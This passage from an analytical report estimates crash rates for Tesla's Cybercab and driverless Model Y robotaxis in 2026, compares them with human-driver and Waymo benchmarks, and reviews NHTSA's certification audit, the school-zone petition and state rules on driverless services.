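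Even with an exact mileage, the crash rate would be very uncertain, because the number of crashes varies by chance. If a fleet averages λ crashes a month and the crashes are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* crashes in a month as λ^*k* e^(−λ)/*k*!. A fleet that averages four crashes a month would have two or fewer in about 24% of months and six or more in about 21%, even if its driving didn't change.

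The same formula also gives a range for the true average, based on the Cybercab's four driverless crashes. If the true average were 1.1, four or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 10.2, four or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, and the top is more than nine times the bottom. The interval accounts only for chance, so missing reports or a wrong mileage would add to the uncertainty.

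### The driverless fleet as a whole

The larger fleet allows a better estimate. Munchen, writing as Motorhead, counts 24 driverless crashes in "nearly 2 million miles" through September. Rounding the distance to 2 million gives one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 56,000 to 130,000 miles.

Most of the cars were probably Model Ys. Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 1 million unsupervised miles on 3 September, the day the Cybercab began carrying passengers (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). About half the distance and 18 of the 24 crashes therefore came before the Cybercab's public service. Model Ys also drove some of the remaining miles, because the Cybercab fleet started small.

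Tesla's announcements make it possible to split the total mileage by period. Dow reports that the total had reached 380,000 miles by 22 July. 苏 describes the end-of-September figure as an eightfold increase on the previous quarter, which implies about 250,000 miles by the end of June. The table treats the million miles announced on 3 September as the total for the end of August.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles (approximate) | Reported crashes | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
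|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 30 June | 250,000 | 6 | 42,000 | 19,000 to 114,000 |
| July and August | 750,000 | 12 | 63,000 | 36,000 to 121,000 |
| September | 1,000,000 | 6 | 167,000 | 77,000 to 454,000 |
| Whole period | 2,000,000 | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

Between the first half of the year and the third quarter, the driverless cars' mileage grew about sevenfold while their crashes tripled. Munchen argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than mileage, but these figures suggest the opposite for the driverless cars.

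The improvement in September may be real. If the crash rate had stayed the same, 24 crashes would split at least as unevenly as 18 and 6 between the first and second million miles only about one time in 44. But a few late reports could weaken this evidence. Three more September crashes would make the split 18 and 9, and a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in eight.

It is also unclear whether Tesla's driverless total includes trips without a passenger. Dow describes the 380,000 miles as all unsupervised driving, while The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* describes them as part of the 2.5 million miles paying customers had traveled. If The Standard is right, the total leaves out the miles empty cars drive between customers, even though Tesla has to report crashes on those trips. If the cars also drove one empty mile for every two with a passenger,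 the true rate would be one crash per 125,000 miles.

The same problem affects the press estimates from early 2026. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles. The mileage estimate builds on Tesla's count of paid miles, which would make the crash rate look too high. But Tesla's second-quarter update lists the San Francisco Bay Area, where human drivers supervise the cars, as part of the Robotaxi service. All 14 crashes happened in Austin, so if the paid miles included Bay Area trips, the rate would look too low.

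Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* calculated one crash per 55,000 miles, based on nine crashes and a Tesla chart showing about 500,000 miles as of November 2025. Gioino gives 700,000 paid miles through the same month, which would make the rate one crash per 78,000 miles.

Using the 10 million miles announced in December could lead to a larger mistake, because they cover about two more months than the records of the 43 robotaxi crashes known by November. Dividing the miles by those crashes gives one crash per 233,000 miles, almost exactly the figure Tesla uses for human drivers.

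### The Cybercab against the Model Y

The September figures allow a rough comparison between Tesla's two robotaxis. Cybercabs were very probably involved in four of that month's six driverless crashes, and Model Ys in the other two. The comparison depends on how the two models split the month's roughly 1 million miles.

Cybercabs made up about 11% of Tesla's driverless vehicles on the Texas register just before the launch, and their number grew quickly afterward. A reasonable low estimate is therefore that Cybercabs drove a tenth of the September miles, and half is probably a high estimate.

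| Cybercab's share of September miles | Miles per Cybercab crash | 95% interval | Miles per Model Y crash | Chance of four or more Cybercab crashes out of six, if both models were equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25,000 | 10,000 to 92,000 | 450,000 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 75,000 | 29,000 to 275,000 | 350,000 | 7% |
| 50% | 125,000 | 49,000 to 459,000 | 250,000 | 34% |

If Cybercabs drove only a tenth of the miles, their four crashes are hard to explain by chance, and they probably had more crashes per mile. If they drove half, the difference is very weak evidence of a higher crash rate.

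The month may also make the Model Y look safer than it is, as it had nine driverless crashes in August. And a higher crash rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the Cybercab drives worse. The Cybercab operated only in Austin, while the Model Y also worked in other cities, and in two of the four Cybercab crashes, another vehicle hit the Cybercab.

### What the human figures count

Press comparisons with human drivers mostly rely on two figures. According to Gioino, Tesla's safety report puts the average driver at one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The other figure, which Gioino and Electrek both attribute to NHTSA, is one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. At one crash per 57,000 miles, the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often as people by the first figure and nearly nine times as often by the second.

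The 229,000-mile figure is hard to interpret without Tesla's definition of a minor collision, which Gioino doesn't give. The same article reports a much higher figure, about 963,000 miles per crash, for Teslas driven without Autopilot, because Tesla's older quarterly reports counted only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or another restraint. Gioino also describes the driver in the 229,000-mile figure as the average American but adds "of a Tesla" in parentheses, which would be a different group.

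The 500,000-mile figure is easier to trace. US police record roughly 6 million crashes a year, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles, which is one crash per 530,000 miles. Drivers often don't call the police after a minor collision, so Electrek lowered the figure to about 200,000 miles. It gave no source for the adjustment, which implies that police records miss three crashes in five. That is close to NHTSA's estimate for crashes that only damage property.

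The comparison needs another correction because the national figure counts each crash once, however many vehicles are involved, whereas a robotaxi company reports every crash that any of its cars is involved in. If two people each drive 500,000 miles and have one crash, with each other, that is one crash in a million miles of driving, but each of them has crashed once in 500,000. Police-reported crashes involve about 1.75 vehicles on average, so the average vehicle is in one about every 286,000 miles. Applying Electrek's correction for unreported crashes as well reduces that to about 114,000 miles.

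| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's driverless crash rate relative to it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 6.0 times | 3.8 to 8.9 |
| Police-reported crashes, per vehicle | 286,000 | 3.4 times | 2.2 to 5.1 |
| Tesla's minor collisions | 229,000 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 4.1 |
| Electrek's estimate with unreported crashes | 200,000 | 2.4 times | 1.5 to 3.6 |
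| Unreported crashes included, per vehicle | 114,000 | 1.4 times | 0.9 to 2.0 |

The intervals include only the chance variation in Tesla's 24 crashes, not any uncertainty in the human figures. With both corrections, the data no longer clearly show that Tesla's driverless cars crash more often than human drivers. The data also don't show that the cars are as safe, because the last row depends on a rough guess about unreported crashes.

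The Cybercab and human figures still cover different kinds of crashes. The pothole and curb incidents make up half of the Cybercab's reported driverless crashes, and even an estimate of unreported human crashes is unlikely to include anything so minor.

Collisions with parked cars are also counted differently for human drivers and robotaxis. When someone backs into an empty car outside its owner's house, crash statistics normally don't count the owner as a driver in a crash. A robotaxi waiting at the curb for its next customer may still have its driving system engaged, so a similar bump can count against it. But it would be wrong to remove every crash in which another driver hit the robotaxi, because the human figures also include crashes in which people were hit from behind at red lights.

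Suppose a fair benchmark excludes the pothole and curb crashes but includes the two collisions with other vehicles. If Cybercabs drove 300,000 miles in September, they had one comparable crash per 150,000 miles, with an interval from 42,000 to 1.2 million miles. Every human benchmark in the table falls inside that range.

Some differences bias the comparison in Tesla's favor. Its robotaxis are new and well maintained, and they avoided highways and drove little late at night. The human figures include old cars, drunk drivers and icy roads. But avoiding highways also biases the comparison against Tesla, because city streets have more crashes per mile.

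### How Waymo compares

When all reported crashes are counted, Tesla and Waymo look more alike than their reputations suggest. Munchen found more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to The Standard. Dividing the miles by the number of reports gives about one report per 81,000 miles, nearly the same as Tesla's figure.

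That calculation overstates Waymo's rate by an unknown amount. It includes Zoox's reports and reports filed after March, but not the miles that go with them. It also includes reports on test cars with drivers and reports from before June 2025, when NHTSA's order covered more minor crashes. Still, it shows that a company with a strong record on injuries can file many crash reports.

The studies of Waymo's safety use narrower outcomes. The largest crash-rate study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and compared Waymo with human drivers in eleven groups of crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a separate comparison of automated and human crashes. Waymo also had significantly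 fewer single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury.

In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2024) found that Waymo's cars were involved in 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated cars, the researchers adjusted that comparison for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which avoids the two-car problem in the 500,000-mile figure.

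Waymo's advantage was larger for crashes that hurt people (80%) than for police-reported crashes overall (55%). This matters for the Cybercab because a count made up mostly of 2 mph scrapes can miss most of a robotaxi's safety advantage. It can also miss a serious danger if the robotaxi's rare bad crashes are worse than a human driver's.

Insurance claims are another check, since people often claim for damage that they never report to the police. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared third-party liability claims over 3.8 million Waymo miles with a human benchmark adjusted by zip code. These claims are for harm to other people or their property. They track fault more closely than crash counts do, because a car that someone hits from behind usually generates no claim against its own insurance.

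A follow-up study covered 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, so newer cars account for very little of the difference.

Waymo has since published larger figures, which Gioino reports as 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's safety data covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*.

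### How far to trust Waymo's studies

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote most of this evidence. The reference list in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows Waymo's Tilia Gode and Trent Victor as authors of both the 56.7-million-mile study and the first insurance study. The company supplies the mileage data, and its researchers choose the human benchmark and the corrections. Each choice can be reasonable and still favor the company. For example, a larger correction for underreporting raises the human crash rate, which makes Waymo look better.

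Peer reviewers can catch a bad method, but they don't usually verify a company's mileage figures. Waymo's crash reports are public, though, so outsiders can check which crashes its researchers included. The insurance studies reached a similar result from different records.

In *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026), David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, says it isn't yet known whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". Waymo chooses where and when its cars operate, and adjusting for city and road type doesn't capture everything about a trip. A sober professional driver on the same route might also crash much less often than the average motorist.

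This is a good reason not to take the exact percentages literally, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. The human benchmark would have to be five times its true value to cancel an 80% reduction in injury crashes, and more than twelve times its true value to cancel a 92% reduction in injury claims. Waymo probably injures fewer people per mile than human drivers in the places it serves.

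None of this applies to Tesla, because its cars have different sensors and software. Tesla's driverless robotaxis had one reported injury crash in nearly 2 million miles, when a Model Y hit a pothole in Dallas. With only one event, the confidence interval runs from one injury crash per 360,000 miles to one per 79 million, so Tesla's injury crash rate could be much higher than Waymo's or lower.

### What a fair Cybercab study would need

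Tesla could make a basic comparison possible by publishing a monthly table for the Cybercab alone, with:

- driverless miles by city, including the miles without a passenger
- the time of day and type of road for those miles
- the miles driven by remote operators
- the software version in use

Researchers would then match those miles to crashes from the same weeks. Before looking at the results, they would need to choose a definition of a crash that works for both robotaxis and human drivers. Injuries, airbag deployments and insurance claims would be good measures, because when a human is driving, these are more likely to be recorded than a scraped bumper. Pothole damage could be counted separately.

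Police-reported crashes are harder to compare, because a company's federal report doesn't always show whether the police wrote one too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore uses a range of assumptions about which automated and human crashes would be police-reportable. If a result holds across the whole range, the missing police data can't be the cause.

The human drivers used for comparison should also drive the same streets and, ideally, do the same kind of work. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, and driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company), all in San Francisco. Austin would suit a similar study because Cybercabs, Model Y robotaxis, Waymos and human ride-hailing drivers all work there. Waymo had driven 6.34 million miles in the city by September 2025, according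 to Gioino.

The Cybercab would have to drive much farther before such a study could find even a large difference. If human-driven vehicles have one police-reported crash per 286,000 miles and the Cybercab has half that rate, researchers would need about 7 million Cybercab miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower.

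One method doesn't require mileage data from Tesla. In a collision between two vehicles, the one that did nothing wrong is involved more or less by chance, so the blameless vehicles roughly represent the traffic on the road. If Cybercabs were 2% of the blameless vehicles in Austin's collisions but 4% of the vehicles that caused them, they would be causing about twice their share. Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses it to compare automated cars with human drivers. The method requires a reliable judgment of who caused each crash, which is easier now that Tesla publishes its robotaxi narratives. It also requires far more collisions than the two known between a driverless Cybercab and another vehicle.

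## What powers do regulators have, and what have they used?

Tesla didn't have to show a low crash rate before putting the Cybercab on the road. No US federal agency tests or approves a new car before it enters service. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterward. By early December 2026 the agency had opened two files that covered the Cybercab, one on how Tesla certified it and one on speeding in school zones. Neither began with a crash, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have opened an investigation into the eight crashes.

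### Certify first, check later

In the US, carmakers certify their own cars, while in Europe they generally need official approval before they can sell a new model. After Tesla's first robotaxi rides, Fortune (2025) quoted NHTSA as saying that it doesn't "preapprove new technologies or vehicle systems". Afterward, according to Condon, the agency investigates only the certifications that it believes might break the rules.

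A company has to recall a car that fails any of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things like brakes, mirrors, lights and crash protection. It also has to recall a car with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the car meets every standard. In a recall, the company has to notify the owners and fix the problem for free.

Bad driving by software falls almost entirely under the second ground, because no federal standard tests whether a car can recognize a curb or obey a traffic light. An audit of the Cybercab's certification would therefore not establish whether its software drives safely.

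### A brake rule that mentions a foot

Many of the standards assume that someone is driving. The brake standard requires service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control", but the passenger Cybercab has no pedal.

Tesla says that the car meets every standard that applies to it, and that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. It doesn't have an exemption, which is a formal permission that NHTSA grants, and says it never needed one. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) mistakenly describes this position as a claim to be exempt.

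This view has some precedent. In 2022 NHTSA stopped requiring fully automated vehicles to have manual controls to meet its crash-protection standards. Teslarati reported that the agency called such controls "logically unnecessary" in a vehicle that only software can drive. The same reasoning extends easily to the brake pedal in such a vehicle.

The precedent also counts against Tesla, because NHTSA made that change by formally amending its rules. It arguably wouldn't have needed an amendment if requirements written for drivers lapsed whenever a car had no driver. In June 2026 the agency proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only automated systems can drive (Alvarez, 2026, *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles*), which suggests it thinks the requirement currently covers them. Agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clear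 up an ambiguity, so this isn't conclusive, but the brake standard is probably the weakest part of Tesla's case.

The brake proposal is one of eight planned changes, which also cover windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors. NHTSA said in September that it hoped to finish them "in the coming months" and that the existing standards would stay in force until then. The brake proposal was not final when the Cybercab launched, according to Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026).

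### The exemption Tesla didn't want

A company whose car can't meet a standard may ask NHTSA for an exemption. The company usually has to argue that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA can attach conditions, and exemptions are limited to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year.

Zoox first tried to avoid applying for an exemption. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, it certified its own robotaxi in 2022, although the vehicle has no manual controls. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the stalemate lasted about two years before Zoox agreed to apply. NHTSA simplified the exemption process in 2025 and approved Zoox's application in the summer of 2026, which allowed the company to start charging passengers.

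Tesla wants to build far more Cybercabs than the 2,500 limit would allow. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reports that Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, answered "No" when asked whether the limit would apply to the car. The limit might not have held Tesla back yet, since the Texas register listed 1,107 Cybercabs on 26 November. But Tesla had added 285 in one day, and five more additions of that size would take the total past 2,500.

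### The audit of Tesla's certification

NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 on 3 September, the day of the first public rides. According to the opening form, the query's purpose is to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification. In particular, the agency wants to know how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

The audit predates the release of the crash records by more than ten weeks, and the form lists "Public Information" as what prompted it, so the audit isn't a response to the crashes.

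A week later NHTSA turned its questions into a legal demand called a special order. The order has 21 requests, and a responsible Tesla officer must swear that the answers are complete and accurate. Tesla risks penalties of up to $139 million if it doesn't answer fully and truthfully, according to Electrek's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026).

Several of NHTSA's requests to Tesla concern temporary controls, according to *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (Rivers, 2026). The agency asks whether a person can drive the car with such controls attached, and whether Tesla relied on them to certify it. NHTSA has some reason to ask, since Teslarati reported that observers had seen Cybercabs with temporary steering wheels and pedals at the factory's crash-test area before production of the version without a steering wheel began in April.

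The order doesn't establish whether Tesla relied on temporary controls, and either answer is awkward for the company. If it did, it has to explain why removing them doesn't violate the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment. If it didn't, it has to explain how a car with no pedal satisfies a rule about a foot control.

NHTSA also demanded any evidence that the Cybercab fails a standard, including results from tests that Tesla considers invalid. This matters because a company defending its own certification would prefer to submit only the tests that went well.

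Tesla had until 30 September to respond. It asked for eight more weeks and got 30 days. It then answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Outsiders therefore can't see which standards Tesla set aside, or why. Test data and designs may well be trade secrets, but it's hard to see how Tesla's reading of a published regulation could be one.

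### How the audit could end

By 23 October, NHTSA had not announced that it had found a violation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). No outcome appears to have become public since Tesla replied.

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reasoning, it can close the file, and other companies could then build any number of cars without manual controls. If it finds that the Cybercab fails a standard, Tesla would normally have to recall the cars. A software update can't add a brake pedal, so Tesla would probably try to persuade NHTSA that the failure has no effect on safety, which can excuse a company from a recall. Tesla could also apply for an exemption, as Zoox did, or challenge the finding in court.

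NHTSA may also finish rewriting the standards before it finishes the audit. Axios suggests that Tesla is betting on this or a favorable ruling. New rules would make it much easier to certify future Cybercabs, but they wouldn't necessarily make a false certification valid for a car Tesla had already built.

Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch* predicted that the audit would probably come to nothing. Moravy has called the agency "a partner", and both sides want the old rules changed. But NHTSA resisted much the same argument from Zoox until the company gave in, and within a week it followed up with Tesla, threatening penalties.

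The question is more urgent because Tesla also plans to sell the car. In October Moravy said that a few buyers should receive their Cybercabs before the year was out. Federal law prohibits selling a new car that doesn't meet the standards, so a finding that the Cybercab doesn't comply would also affect buyers if it came after those deliveries.

### The petition about school zones

Anyone can ask NHTSA to investigate a possible defect. On 23 September the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed the speed limit in active school zones when the automated driving system is engaged. It opened a file, DP26010, on 9 October.

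There is little evidence so far. NHTSA's form lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. Three are social media reports included in the petition. The fourth is listed as a complaint to the agency and may be the petition itself, which has its own complaint number. If so, the form covers only three events. It doesn't show how many of those three involved a Cybercab.

The allegation would still be serious if true. Suppose a school-zone limit drops from 30 mph to 20 mph and a child steps out about 10 m ahead of a car. With a half-second delay and hard braking on a dry road, a car going 20 mph would stop just short of the child. A car going 30 mph would still be moving at about 26 mph when it reached the child.

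NHTSA must decide on a petition within 120 days of receiving it. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates a deadline of about 21 January 2027 for this one. Granting the petition would start a formal defect investigation. Denying it would end the matter unless new evidence turned up, and NHTSA would have to publish its reasons. It published them in the Federal Register when it denied an earlier petition about the emergency door releases in a 2022 Tesla Model 3, after reviewing complaints and other records.

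The agency had not decided by 13 October, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), and no decision appears to have followed by early December. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in late 2025 because its cars had failed to slow or stop properly for school buses, according to the same article. So the agency can act on dangerous driving before anyone is hurt.

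### From crash reports to a recall

NHTSA's handling of Avride, a self-driving company that works with Uber, shows what can happen when crash reports do raise concern. The Machine Record traces the case through press reports and the agency's documents.

NHTSA had identified 16 crashes of cars using Avride's system, many in Dallas and some in Austin. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Only one crash caused an injury, which was minor and didn't require a hospital visit. But the crashes had features in common: the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

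On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. At this stage investigators look for a pattern in the crashes and usually ask the company for data. If they remain concerned, they can move to an engineering analysis, which is more detailed and may include tests. After that, the agency can ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one. Companies often recall their cars before the process gets that far.

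Avride filed its recall on 20 August, 106 days after the investigation began. The recall covered 223 vehicles whose software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or leaving a safe distance. The remedy was a software update for the whole fleet by 31 August. Avride had said that its incidents were becoming less frequent per mile, but a company must still fix a specific fault when its crash rate is falling.

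Other cases take much longer. NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, which covers 3.2 million vehicles, has been open since October 2024. By March 2026 it had grown from four crashes to nine and the agency had escalated it, Newsday reported. In July the agency was still requesting data for its engineering analysis, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fault is harder to define than a bad lane change, because the software has to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warn the driver in time.

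### Why the eight crashes haven't led to an investigation

NHTSA can open an investigation after one crash or none, and its decision usually depends on whether a fault seems likely to recur. The eight Cybercab crashes don't show an obvious fault of this kind. The pothole and curb crashes come closest to a pattern, since the software may have misjudged the height of the ground both times.

NHTSA might see a stronger pattern if it considered Tesla's robotaxis as a single fleet. The Model Ys have hit a pole, a trailer hitch and two chains, which are similar to the stationary objects in the Avride case. The other four Cybercab crashes involved cars with test drivers, but that wouldn't rule out an investigation, since every Avride car also had someone in the driver's seat.

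The agency can also read the test-driver narratives that Tesla redacted. If the Philadelphia narrative described a Cybercab driving straight into a stopped car, investigators would probably ask for video and data.

Regulators could look into the crashes without announcing it, and the absence of a public investigation doesn't clear Tesla. NHTSA opened its Avride investigation five months after the December 2025 injury crash in that case, and by early December 2026 only about three months had passed since the first Cybercab rides.

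NHTSA has other open investigations that could affect the Cybercab. Condon lists one into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using driver assistance, and another into whether Tesla reported crashes late. Electrek describes the Cybercab's software as very similar to the version in customers' cars. A fault that NHTSA finds in customers' cars might therefore also exist in the Cybercab, but the agency would have to check, because the two versions may handle the same situation differently.

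### What the states control

The federal government generally regulates how companies build cars, and the states regulate who may drive and which services may carry passengers. This division doesn't suit driverless cars well, because the car is also the driver. States have addressed this in different ways.

| State | What a driverless passenger service needs | Tesla's position in fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
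| Texas | Authorization from the Department of Motor Vehicles | Driverless Cybercabs and Model Ys carry passengers |
| Pennsylvania | A certificate from the Department of Transportation, plus permission to carry paying passengers | No automated-vehicle permit; Cybercabs test with human drivers |
| California | A Department of Motor Vehicles permit and a separate one from the Public Utilities Commission | Human drivers supervise the ride-hailing cars |

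Texas is the most permissive of the three, but it has become stricter. It legalized driverless cars in 2017 and barred cities from regulating them. A 2025 law began requiring state authorization. The company attests that its cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails, and it has to give emergency workers instructions for dealing with them. The state can suspend the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

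Texas also uses a form of self-certification, relying mainly on the company's statements rather than a driving test for each car. The state requires driverless cars to comply with federal safety standards, so if NHTSA found that the Cybercab doesn't, Tesla's Texas authorization could be at risk too.

A Pennsylvania law passed in 2022 requires a company to have a certificate to run a highly automated vehicle on public roads, whether or not a human is on board. California goes furthest in dividing approval into stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers. These steps take time, but they give officials several chances to refuse or impose conditions before a driverless service opens.

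### Why a test Cybercab can go where a driverless one can't

These state laws don't count driver assistance as automated driving, so they treat a test Cybercab with a licensed driver at the wheel much like any other car with driver assistance. The human is legally the driver and can get a ticket. Tesla could therefore test in Philadelphia without the certificate that a driverless service would need.

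Federal law also lets established carmakers use public roads to test cars that don't meet the safety standards, as long as they don't sell the cars afterward. Tesla may have relied on this exemption when it tested Cybercabs without steering wheels in Austin before the launch, although it hasn't published its legal basis for those tests.

The rule makes sense if the human really is a backup, but it also lets a company test an unfinished automated system under lighter rules by describing it as driver assistance. Under the same classification, Tesla doesn't have to report most minor test crashes to NHTSA. To close this gap, a state could require permits for any prototype that its maker intends to run without a driver, even while a person still supervises it.

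### Faster approval or stricter checks?

The best argument for faster approval is that some old requirements serve no purpose in a driverless car. A brake pedal that nobody is supposed to use doesn't make the car safer, and a passenger who kicked it by accident could cause a crash. The annual limit on exemptions is also crude, because it restricts safe and dangerous designs to the same number of cars.

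Supporters add that delay leads to more deaths. Nearly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and Waymo's record suggests that good automated driving could prevent many injuries. This argument is weaker for the Cybercab, because Waymo achieved that record with cars that have steering wheels and pedals. Tesla's Model Ys also drive themselves without an exemption. Removing the controls doesn't improve the driving, though it makes a robotaxi cheaper and roomier, which could help the service spread.

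The case for stricter checks is that Tesla has to certify the Cybercab's brakes and lights, but no federal rule required it to show NHTSA that the car could drive safely, for example by staying off sidewalks. If regulators rely on investigations, they will find some faults only after the cars have crashed, and the people in the other vehicles never agreed to take that risk.

It also depends heavily on information from the company. According to a letter that Senator Markey's office published, Tesla may receive no data when a crash destroys the car's communication system, so its safety figures could miss some of the worst crashes. This problem should be smaller for the Cybercab, because Tesla would notice if one of its own taxis disappeared. Secrecy is the greater concern, because outsiders can't check a certification argument or an account of a test-driver crash that they aren't allowed to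 read.

Even with stricter checks, regulators couldn't demand statistical proof of safety before launch, because that would take millions of miles that the car hasn't yet driven. They could instead let a fleet grow in stages, with each increase depending on its miles and crashes so far. Tesla told NHTSA that it planned to expand gradually, but Tesla sets the pace itself.

NHTSA can settle the dispute over pedals separately from the one over driving ability. It could drop the foot-control rule for cars that have no driver and still require their makers to publish mileage and release crash narratives, and require the cars to pass a driving test. An exemption would have let the agency attach such conditions to the Cybercab from the start. If Tesla's self-certification stands, NHTSA will have to impose them through new rules or further orders.
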